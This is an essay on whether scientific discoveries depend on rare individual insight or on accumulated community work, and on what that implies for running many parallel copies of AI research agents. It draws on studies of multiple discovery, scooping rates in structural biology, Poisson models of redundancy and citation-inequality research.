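# Individual insight or shared accumulation: where discoveries come from and what many parallel AI researchers would add

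## Two models of discovery and why they matter for automated research

Two standard accounts describe where scientific discoveries come from. The individual-insight model holds that breakthroughs depend on rare people of exceptional ability, whom greater numbers cannot replace. The accumulation model holds that breakthroughs come from a growing, connected community whose members build on one another's results, so if one person had not made a breakthrough, someone else usually would have soon. Historians and sociologists debated this long before computers could do research. The debate now bears on a practical question, because AI companies are building systems that do research and can run as many copies as the hardware allows. The question is whether a thousand copies of an AI researcher would make a thousand times as much progress as one copy, ten times as much, or hardly any more.

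A thousand is a modest figure here. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one company's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a possible error of ten times in either direction. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day by 500,000, the average number of tokens models output on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. It assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

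Current use of AI agents is on a much smaller scale. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own with tools such as code and a computer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research staff in mid-August 2026 used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such counts because research has many bottlenecks. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

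### Three questions in one

The two models combine three questions whose answers can vary independently. The first is how much of the total the top contributors account for (inequality). The second is how soon someone else would have made a discovery if its discoverer had not (replaceability). The third is how much contributors gain from one another.

The history of gene editing can support either model, depending on whether one looks at who won the Nobel Prize or at when each result appeared. Many bacteria carry CRISPR, an array of repeated DNA that helps them fight off viruses. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed how to turn part of this defence into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, and they won the prize for it. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius received much less credit, but it published a very similar result within months, so a world without Doudna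 and Charpentier would probably have had the tool at about the same time. Both groups also built on earlier work. Japanese researchers had noticed the repeats in 1987, but scientists at the food company Danisco and their collaborators didn't show by experiment that the repeats gave bacteria immunity until 2007.

### The dispute in AI forecasting

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked what such a country would do for biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise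 the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold.

His main reason is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, "suggesting skill and not random search". He adds that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. CRISPR, he writes, had been known since the 1980s, but 25 years passed before anyone saw its use for gene editing. He also writes that successful projects were often scrappy afterthoughts rather than massively funded efforts. He believes most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at once. He puts the speedup at ten times rather than a hundred because some discoveries must wait for others and experiments take time. At that rate, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10 years.

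The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Repeated success does suggest skill, but a scientist with one famous result also gets money, students and equipment, which make a second result more likely. The CRISPR delay was only five years if counted from the experimental proof of immunity in 2007, and for much of the time before that, biologists didn't yet know what the repeats were for. More geniuses might have shortened that earlier period too, but they would have had to work through the intermediate steps rather than spot a use that everyone had overlooked.

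Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, answered in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that current methods would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He wrote that he had been a straight-A student but turned out to be a mediocre researcher, because he was good at answering questions but bad at doubting what he had learned. He argued that Copernicus and Einstein went against everything in their textbooks, while AI developers train and test their models on questions with known answers. Three months later he made the point again with the board game Go, saying that mastering the game is impressive but inventing it is harder (Fortune, 2025).

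Wolf and Amodei both hold the individual-insight model of discovery, but they disagree about whether AI systems have the insight. Wolf says he agrees with Amodei that rare paradigm shifts, one or two a year, account for most scientific progress. He also said in advance what would count as meeting his bar. He expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work before long, but said this would not count, while opening up a new field of mathematics would. His remark that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts described early 2025. Later results have made it out of date, but that doesn't refute his stricter claim about paradigm shifts.

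Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that progress in AI research seldom needs such leaps. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this account, large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources. This seems to conflict with the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, but that essay is about biology, and the two fields may differ.

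Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the most general case for accumulation. They argue that past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual minds: larger primate groups, then language, then writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They therefore expect more from societies of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide a task and recombine the results, than from one enormous mind. But their cases are transitions that took centuries or longer. A community can create all the preconditions for a discovery and still wait a long time for one person to make it, and the history of writing provides little evidence about how long that wait might be.

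### What the best of many attempts is worth

The simplest mathematical version of the individual-insight model treats each researcher as one draw from a distribution of quality and counts only the best draw. AI developers do the same thing in best-of-N, where they run N independent attempts and keep the best one. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The last 900 attempts therefore add only 0.7. A more able system, with a mean one standard deviation higher, would reach 3.5 on the same scale with just 100 attempts. When quality has a thin-tailed distribution like this one, improving the researcher raises the best result more than running many more copies does.

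If quality instead follows a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, the best of N attempts grows as N^(1/α), where a smaller exponent α means more extreme results. This is because the chance that an attempt exceeds a quality x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and the best of N attempts typically lands where that chance is about one in N. For the company with a thousand copies, the gain would be a thousandfold at α = 1, about 32-fold at α = 2 and tenfold at α = 3.

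The case for running more attempts is strongest when outcomes are most unequal, provided that every attempt has some chance of an extreme result. Many people draw the opposite conclusion, that if a few results are worth more than all the rest together, it is better to find the genius than to add more researchers. The main question is whether every attempt does have that chance. Chan and colleagues allow that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case those researchers would have no chance of an extreme result, however many attempts they made.

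Standard deviations measure a result's quality, but its value may rise much faster. If each additional standard deviation triples a result's value, the best of a thousand draws from a normal distribution is worth about 35 times a typical draw. Best-of-N also needs someone to recognise the best attempt, which is easy where there is a scorer (a program that grades every attempt automatically) and hard where judging an idea takes years.

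### When results build on one another

In the accumulation model, each result also helps everyone else achieve more. For example, in a video for prospective investors transcribed by Willison (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described AI training techniques that he called compute multipliers. A fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100. "They build on each other," Brown said. Two fourfold multipliers that work independently give a sixteenfold gain. If two laboratories each find one and share them, both get the sixteenfold gain without further research, rather than the fourfold gain each would have if they kept their findings secret. Brown was making a sales pitch, and techniques that remove the same waste would not multiply in full, but the same reasoning applies to many kinds of result.

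The economics paper *Recipes and Economic Growth* connects this picture with the mathematics of best draws. Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that draws from a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed, can generate steady exponential growth. Paul Romer and Martin Weitzman stressed that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. The paper shows that combination can replace the heavy tail, because thin-tailed distributions also generate exponential growth if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of possible combinations.

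For example, ten ingredients allow 1,024 combinations. Two researchers who each know ten ingredients, with none in common, have about 2,000 combinations between them if they never talk. If they pool what they know, they have twenty ingredients and about a million combinations. The expected best combination, on the bell curve used above, then rises from about 3.4 standard deviations to 4.9. Connecting researchers creates these opportunities, but someone still has to test the combinations to get results.

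### Parallel returns, redundancy and serial depth

Growth economists compress the effect of numbers into the parallel-returns exponent, λ (lambda). It is the power to which the number of researchers is raised to give the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues use a standard form of the equation, in which A is the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

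The left side is the pace of improvement. The term with A represents what past results contribute, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With everything else fixed, multiplying the number of researchers by 1,000 multiplies the pace by 1,000 at λ = 1, by about 32 at λ = 1/2, by 10 at λ = 1/3 and by only 2 at λ = 0.1. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, and Chan and colleagues' average of estimates for three AI subfields is 1.40.

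Measuring λ is not enough to tell which model of discovery is right. A lottery among isolated researchers with a Pareto exponent of 2 would produce λ = 1/2, but so might a well-connected community that duplicates much of its work. Distinguishing between them requires changing how researchers are connected and observing the effect.

Redundancy is the share of research effort that repeats what others are finding at the same time. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second factory doubles output, whereas a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Chance alone causes a good deal of redundancy. If a thousand agents each pick one of a thousand equally promising directions at random, they cover about 632 of them, and 37% of the effort is redundant. With only a hundred directions worth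 trying, 90% is redundant.

Serial depth is the number of research steps that must wait for earlier steps, however many researchers there are. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Similarly, in AI research, large training runs can take three months or more, so a line of work that needs four runs of that length in succession takes at least a year at any headcount. Faster thinking shortens only the steps that consist of thinking. Trammell therefore objects that the standard equation, with a fixed λ, implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress, when in reality there is a ceiling that rises only as the tools for dividing and recombining work improve.

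### What copying changes

Exceptional ability is rare among people and is lost when they die, which is much of why the individual-insight model has always been persuasive. But if one AI system had Einstein's ability, its developer could run as many copies as its chips would hold. That ability would no longer be scarce, and the two models would then differ mainly on what else a company should use its computing power for.

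| Change | Individual-insight model | Accumulation model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many copies of an ordinary system | Little extra progress | Much more, if the copies share results |
| A more able system, same number of copies | A large jump | A gain, within the limits of what the community already knows |
| No communication between copies | Little loss | A large loss |
| Loss of the single best researcher | A long delay | A short delay, because others are close behind |

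It is unclear how close current systems are to having such ability. The part most often said to be missing is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, and Anthropic still considers it a human advantage. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. An AI judge preferred the suggestion from the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and the one from the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the results show that its models are improving but not that they match people. If a model does develop research taste, all its copies will have it at once.

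Copies of one AI researcher will also share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because copies share their biases. In the best-of-N model, if the quality of any two copies' attempts has a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the variation is independent between copies. The expected best of a thousand attempts then falls from 3.2 standard deviations above the mean to 1.6, about what a dozen independent attempts would give. Developers may be able to reduce this loss. Trammell expects that artificial networks, which are far easier to reshape than brains, could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones.

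## How often the same discovery is made twice

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone with the US Patent Office on the same day. A discovery that two or more people or groups make independently is called a multiple, and one with a single discoverer is called a singleton. Multiples are the oldest evidence for the accumulation model. Each one shows that the discovery did not depend on the person who became famous for it. Multiples also weaken the case for large gains from running many researchers in parallel, because when several people find the same thing, all but one of them could have worked on something else.

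In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries, including the apparent singletons, are "in principle multiples", as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. On this view, singletons are "merely forestalled multiples", as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes them. Usually, one person publishes and everybody else who was getting close stops. One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.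 Merton also pointed to scientists' hurry to publish first, which makes little sense unless they believe that someone else is close to the same discovery.

Merton accepted that geniuses exist. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) defines them as scientists whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken a whole group of lesser scientists to make them all. By this definition, a company could in principle replace a genius with enough copies of an ordinary AI system. Merton's evidence was that undeniable geniuses had made many discoveries that others also made independently. This shows that other people could match particular discoveries, but we can learn little from it about how many ordinary scientists it takes to match a genius, or how long they need.

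The hypothesis is also very hard to refute. Multiple discoveries confirm it, and its defenders can always say that someone else would have made a single discovery if the first person hadn't got there sooner. Merton called it "apparently incorrigible", in a passage that Whitty (2014) quotes in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*. Testing it further requires knowing how common multiple discoveries are.

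### Why a list cannot give a rate

Ogburn and Thomas searched for multiples rather than sampling discoveries and checking how many had a second discoverer, so we can't calculate from their list what share of discoveries were multiples. Their 148 cases would be 15% of a thousand discoveries, but only 0.15% of a hundred thousand. The writer Brian Potter makes the same point in an essay reposted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). He says that multiples can't be very rare, given so many examples, but that we can't work out the rate from the examples.

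Lists of repeated discoveries also grow with the effort put into searching. Merton had 264 cases. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reached 1,434 after a decade of manual searching. Historians search hardest around famous discoveries, where a forgotten co-discoverer is most likely to turn up, and rarely look for a second discoverer of a minor result.

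Deciding when two discoveries are the same is also difficult. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued that the supposed co-discoverers of energy conservation had produced various elements that others soon combined into the theory. Critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same discovery. Bikard, a management scholar who has tried to revive the subject, thinks this criticism may have stopped a useful line of research from developing.

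### Attempts at a rate

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had "anticipated" their work, or scooped them. Clancy reports the results in *How common is independent discovery?*, an essay that reviews most of the evidence on rates. 63% said they had been scooped at least once, and 16% more than once. The more useful figure for estimating a rate is the 1.2% who said they had already been scooped on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.

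The career figure and the project figure are consistent despite the gap between them. A scientist with a 2.5% risk of being scooped on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. Scooping can therefore be common over a scientific career but rare for any one project. However, Hagstrom relied on what scientists knew and remembered, and those who had avoided a topic because others were working on it had no scooping to report there.

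Structural biology allows a more complete count. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem with one right answer, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The deposit stays confidential for about two to six months, until around the time the paper appears. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the dates to find races, which they defined as cases where a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public, so the second team could not have copied the first. In 2013, for example, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March, and a team in Leiden deposited an almost identical one on 3 April. Irvine's structure was released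 in June and Leiden's in August.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races to solve the structure of the same protein between 1999 and 2017. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%, and a given project had about a 3% chance of losing one. When Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to estimate the risk of being scooped between submission and publication, the average answer was 27%. The question described an unusually promising project, and comparable projects in the archive had an 8% risk, so the biologists overestimated it about threefold. They may also have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two structures of the same protein.

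In these races, the losing teams' structures were almost as good as the winners'. Their average resolution, a standard measure of quality, was 2.33 ångströms, compared with 2.32 for the winners. If a winning team had dropped out, biologists would usually have had an equally good structure within months.

The count leaves out teams that had collected their x-ray data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. In the records where Hill and Stein could compare the two groups, they found 1,778 such teams against 979 that had already deposited, so including them would nearly triple the number of scoops. Teams that gave up altogether at that stage, or never started because they knew about a rival, left no trace. In the field's early days, an honour system discouraged crystallographers from taking on a protein that someone else was known to be working on, but it broke down as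 the field grew. The rate is also low partly because nobody races to be first with follow-ups on proteins whose basic structure is already public, and many deposits are of this kind.

Painter and colleagues (2020) used new technical words as a sign of new ideas. They looked for words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later authors kept using. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2 or 3% is nearer the truth. The method misses any discovery that needs no new word, and two papers can use the same new word for different ideas.

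Bikard looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, which probably means they regard the two as one discovery. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, his own account of the work, describes 10,927 pairs found this way. The medical database he searched holds 29.3 million papers, so the rate would be about four pairs for every 10,000 papers. But most papers could never have qualified, because the method needs at least five citations for each paper and the full text of at least three papers that cite both. If one paper in ten qualified, there would be about four pairs for every thousand eligible papers. The method also misses pairs in which one team got all the credit, or in which the losing team never published.

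Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held an interference proceeding to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period and gets 0.02%. Inventors have good reason to search existing patents before they spend money on an idea, and to word their claims to avoid overlapping with anyone else's, so many near-duplicates would never reach an interference.

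For scientific papers, the better estimates of overlap are around 3%, though the early losers in structural biology suggest that the real figure is perhaps three times as large. Even 9% would be far too low to support Merton's claim that multiples are the rule.

### What a rate implies about extra researchers

The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that multiples might be mostly due to chance. He pictured a thousand blindfolded people each reaching up to pick one of a thousand apples. Some apples would be chosen by one person, some by two or three, and many by no one. Simonton later developed this idea into a statistical account of multiples.

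In this account there is a fixed pool of findable ideas, and discoverers land on them at random, with an average of μ (mu) discoverers per idea. The number who land on any particular idea then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events:

P(k discoverers) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The chance that nobody finds a given idea is the value at k = 0, which is e^(−μ). At μ = 1, 37% of ideas go unfound, another 37% have one discoverer, and 26% have two or more. So among the 63% of ideas that someone finds, about four in ten are multiples. Doubling the number of researchers raises μ to 2, which leaves 14% of ideas unfound. The share found rises from 63% to 86%, an increase of only 37%, because most of the new researchers find things that somebody else already had.

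If instead 3% of discoveries are multiples, μ is about 0.06, because the share of multiples is about μ/2 when μ is small. The community has then found only 5.8% of the findable ideas. Doubling the effort raises that to 11.3%, a gain of 94%.

| Average discoverers per idea (μ) | Discoveries that are multiples | Chance that a discoverer has a rival with the same idea | Extra discoveries from doubling the effort |
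|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 1 | 42% | 63% | 37% |
| 3 | 84% | 95% | 5% |

The last two columns always add up to 100%. Doubling the community is like adding a second one of the same size, which finds as many ideas as the first. But an idea counts as an extra discovery only if the first community missed it, which has a probability of e^(−μ). This is also the chance that a discoverer has no rival.

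In this model, the more replaceable individual researchers are, the less adding more of them helps. This weakens any attempt to use Newton and Leibniz to argue that discovery depends on numbers rather than genius, and therefore that many more AI researchers would make many more discoveries. Frequent multiples would support the first claim but undermine the second. Rare multiples imply the reverse, because a typical discoverer has no immediate substitute and twice as many researchers would find nearly twice as much. Doubling the number of researchers corresponds to a parallel-returns exponent λ of about 0.45 at μ = 1 and about 0.96 at μ = 0.06. The missing early races don't change the estimate for rare multiples much. If the true rate of multiples is 9%, doubling the effort still yields 83% more discoveries.

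Redundancy can be useful. Merton complained that officials who wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication" looked only at the scientists who had succeeded and forgot how many others had tried the same problem and failed. Suppose each team working on an important problem has a one-in-ten chance of solving it. With thirty teams, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, and on average three will. A funder who cuts the thirty teams to ten because two of the three solutions were superfluous lowers the chance of getting any solution to 65%. Merton added that a second discovery helps confirm the first and makes other scientists less likely to overlook it.

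A team that loses a race does not necessarily waste its work, because some of what looks redundant at the start of a project turns into something new by the end. In Hill and Stein's data, teams that lost early in a project took on average 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost late. The early losers tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's structure to help solve their own.

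### Ideas that many people look for

The Poisson model assumes that every idea is equally likely to attract discoverers, but the evidence contradicts this. In Hill and Stein's data, 5.6% of races had three or more competitors, while the model predicts about 2% when μ is 0.06. Li and colleagues also found that ideas with many discoverers are much more common than a Poisson distribution predicts in four sets of multiples: Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and a set they identified from citation networks.

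Li and colleagues take this as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable, but it seems better evidence that some ideas are. Their set includes only discoveries made by more than one person or group, so counting the discoverers of each doesn't show how many other discoveries had only one.

The ideas that many teams pursue at once seem to be the important ones. In Hill and Stein's study, papers on proteins that teams raced to study received an average of 26 citations in their first five years, against 17 for papers on other proteins. Citations are a slightly suspect measure, since a race might itself draw attention to a protein. But Hill and Stein also predicted citations from what scientists could have known before they began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans, and Clancy reports that the most promising proteins attracted far more teams. The most popular group of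 similar proteins had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Similarly, patent examiners are more likely to reject an application for repeating an earlier patent if the earlier patent is valuable.

Suppose important ideas have an average of one discoverer each and ordinary ideas an average of 0.05. Doubling the number of researchers, with their interests unchanged, would increase ordinary discoveries by 95% but important ones by only 37%. Counting papers would then overstate how useful the extra researchers were.

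Researchers also distort the calculation by avoiding one another. If Price's thousand pickers could see, and each chose a different apple, there would be no multiples, but there would also be no apples left. A low rate of multiples could therefore come from researchers dividing the work well in a field that has nearly run out of ideas, rather than from an abundance of ideas. Structural biologists seem too secretive for this to be the whole explanation in their field. 80% of the biologists in the survey said that they rarely or never circulate findings before publication.

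A company running its own AI agents could record what each one is working on and assign the next agent a different idea. A thousand agents with a thousand equally good ideas to choose from would then make 1,000 distinct discoveries, instead of the 632 expected if each chose at random. This is a gain of 58% with the same research effort, though the coordination would not create any new ideas for the agents to find.

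### Whether the pool of ideas runs out

When multiples are rare, the size of the pool hardly matters for a doubling of research effort, but it matters a great deal for the much larger increases that AI companies have in mind. If μ starts at 0.06 and the pool is fixed, ten times the effort finds nearly eight times as many ideas. A hundred times the effort finds about 17 times as many, and so does a thousand times the effort, because a hundredfold increase is already enough to find practically everything in the pool.

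Real pools are not fixed, because discoveries make other discoveries possible. Whitty gives several examples from mathematics in which an "unlocking idea" led to more than one proof. In 2005 Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım made a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers after almost twenty years of stalemate, and in 2013 Zhang and Maynard independently used it to make major advances. Around 1980 Egorychev and Falikman each proved the same conjecture, which dated from 1926. Both used an inequality from geometry that had itself been discovered twice independently, in 1936 and 1937. In such cases the problem may have been known for decades, but the proof could be found only after someone had supplied the idea it needed.

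These examples fit the accumulation model. More researchers would use up the current ideas faster, but they would also produce more unlocking ideas, so the pool might keep pace. Whether it would keep pace with a thousandfold increase in researchers depends on serial depth, meaning how long each unlocking step takes, which counts of multiples don't measure. Whitty also suggests that some tools make multiples less likely. When a proof depends on very advanced methods, only a small group may be able to use them, and the members of that group tend to coordinate. His example is a graph theory problem that a doctoral student solved in 1998 with methods in which his supervisor was a leading expert. Whitty thinks it very unlikely that anyone else would have proved it at the same time. Two sets of mathematicians had posed the problem at about the same time, so evidently many more people could pose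 it than solve it.

### How long the wait for a substitute would be

If a discoverer drops out, someone else may make the discovery five years later, even if nobody else was close to it at the time. Clancy estimates the wait by assuming that the yearly chance of someone else making an abandoned discovery equals the risk of being scooped during a one-year project, which is 2 to 3%. At those rates, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after twenty years is 54 to 67% (0.97^20 to 0.98^20), and the median wait is 23 to 34 years. If the project takes two years, the yearly chance is about half as large, and 74 to 82% of abandoned discoveries would still not have been made after twenty years.

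If this result held for every kind of discovery, it would refute Merton's hypothesis, but the same arithmetic gives a different answer for important ideas. If their yearly chance of being found is 10%, a figure Clancy uses only as an illustration, just 12% of them remain unfound after twenty years, and the typical wait is less than seven years. He concludes that the main body of scientific knowledge would probably grow in much the same way without any particular scientist, but that many of its minor branches would not.

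The calculation's weakest assumption is that the yearly chance is constant. For CRISPR gene editing, the chance must have been close to zero in 1990, before anyone understood the bacterial repeats, and very high by 2012. An average over those years would be too high for 1990 and too low for 2012. For other discoveries, the chance may fall over time as people stop thinking about the problem.

This is hard to check directly because once a discovery is public, the people best able to make it again read about it instead. Wars that cut scientific communities off from each other are a partial exception. Patent records provide another rough check. Clancy estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over a later decade, or about 0.8% a year. That figure omits people who found the earlier patent and stopped, and it may include some who were copying.

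Discoveries that looked unimportant beforehand are probably the least likely to be made twice. Few people search for them, so if one researcher gives up, nobody else may try for decades, yet some turn out to be very important. The bacterial repeats behind CRISPR drew little attention for years. A large number of AI researchers could add more here than on famous problems, where human scientists already duplicate one another's work, but only if some of the AIs worked on questions that did not look promising.

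## Citation networks and the inequality of contributions

The Ortega hypothesis holds that great scientific advances normally rest on many modest results by ordinary scientists. For example, gene editing came to depend on the CRISPR repeats that Japanese researchers noticed in 1987, though they could not have known it would. The hypothesis is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists. Reference lists can be used to test both hypotheses because they are a partial record of the work each paper drew on.

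### Whom influential papers cite

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole published the best-known early test in 1972. They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up the people it cited. According to the blog Nintil, which reviews this literature, 60% of the citations went to physicists at nine top departments, who made up 21% of the profession, and 70% went to physicists with at least one award, who made up 26%. Less successful papers also cited the elite heavily. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists.

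They also reported that 80% of a year's articles in *Physical Review*, a leading journal, had four citations or fewer in the 1966 Science Citation Index, and 47% had one or none. In his *Spectator* column *Shoddy research*, Dixon (1972) took the results to mean that only a minority of scientists contribute to progress. But each edition of the index covered a single year, so a paper that got four citations in 1966 could have collected dozens over its lifetime.

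The Coles' main percentages also show how much the elite drew on everyone else. Physicists at the nine departments got nearly three times as many citations as their numbers would predict, but 40% of the citations still went to people elsewhere. The Coles argued that these people were easy to replace, and that it would be much harder to find a substitute for Murray Gell-Mann, a leading particle physicist of the time, than for somebody he had cited once. That's plausible, but citations can't establish it, since they don't show who else could have done the work. Even if almost any microbiologist could have noticed the bacterial repeats, someone had to, and with fewer microbiologists it might have taken longer.

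Stephen Cole later changed his mind. In 1985 he and a co-author, Meyer, looked at physics departments' hiring of assistant professors, which rose and then fell between 1963 and 1975. If there had been only a small, fixed supply of good physicists, a larger intake should have contained a smaller share of people whose work others cited, but the share barely changed. Contributions were still very unequal, with 45% of those hired from 1963 to 1965 receiving no citations over 11 years. But hiring more people brought in proportionately more of the productive ones, and Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific advance depends on how many people enter science.

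This is evidence against the idea that a few people matter and the rest are surplus, but only for changes in the number of researchers of the size that physics saw in those years. The problem for AI developers is that the thousandth copy of a system may do what the others are already doing. They don't face the decline in ability that Cole and Meyer were testing for, because every copy is exactly as able as the first.

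In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test, ranking about 870,000 papers from 2003 and nearly ten million of their references by citations. In all four fields they examined, papers in the top 1% cited other top-1% papers more often than less successful papers did. This contradicts the Ortega hypothesis, which implies that highly cited papers should draw on middling work as much as other papers do. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical sciences and especially the social sciences, where the database covered only 3% of references.

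To test whether authors simply cite whatever is already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with references from 2002 only, which were too recent for citing authors to know how successful they would be. The results were much the same. However, a fashionable topic could produce this pattern without any exceptionally important papers, because its papers get many citations and mostly cite one another. Bornmann and colleagues also note that top papers cite a good deal of middling work, and that nobody knows whether those papers would have been possible without it.

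The timing of a citation count also matters. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) reports that sources that eventually gathered 60 or more citations often had four or fewer when other researchers built on them. John Goodenough's work had fewer than 15 citations when experimental physicists took it up in the mid-1990s, though both his papers and theirs later became highly cited. A count made in 1995 would have made his papers look ordinary. Some of the giants in the Newton hypothesis became highly cited only because other researchers built on their work.

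### What reference lists leave out

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, who criticised the Coles' work in the 1980s, argued that reference lists are too incomplete to settle the question. If ten papers each establish a small result and an eleventh combines them, later authors will often cite only the eleventh, and the first ten gradually disappear from the record. Reference lists also seldom include technicians and instrument makers. Nintil doubts that such omissions are common today, and suspects that they hide famous work even more than obscure work. For example, thousands of papers use PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, without citing the paper that introduced it.

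Research on the Ortega hypothesis shows how a famous name can get too much credit. In *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, Hoerman and Nowicke (1995) checked the Coles' quotation against Ortega's book and found that the Coles had given the wrong page numbers and altered the wording. Later authors repeated similar errors, which suggests that they had copied the reference without opening the book. Hoerman and Nowicke also argue that Ortega never held the view named after him. He did not distinguish elite scientists from ordinary ones, because he thought that all modern scientists were narrow specialists and belonged to the masses. The hypothesis was Jonathan Cole's, but Ortega got many of the citations.

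Fame probably doesn't inflate the citation counts of established scientists very much. Nintil describes a study of biomedical researchers who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Their papers from the year before the appointment gained about three extra citations each, and older papers gained none. The Coles found that physicists who were about to win a Nobel Prize averaged 62 citations in 1961, compared with 42 for recent winners. But all these people were prominent before they won, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how much an early lucky success helps an unknown scientist.

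### Luck and a personal factor

The inequality is extreme. In a 2014 count that Nintil cites, about 15 million people published something between 1996 and 2011, but only 1% of them published every year. That 1% accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than 1,000 citations. They may have had more highly cited papers because they wrote more papers, better ones, or both.

In 2016 Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published regularly for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while the chemist John Fenn published his prizewinning work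 after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same, so that timing depended only on how many papers people published at each stage.

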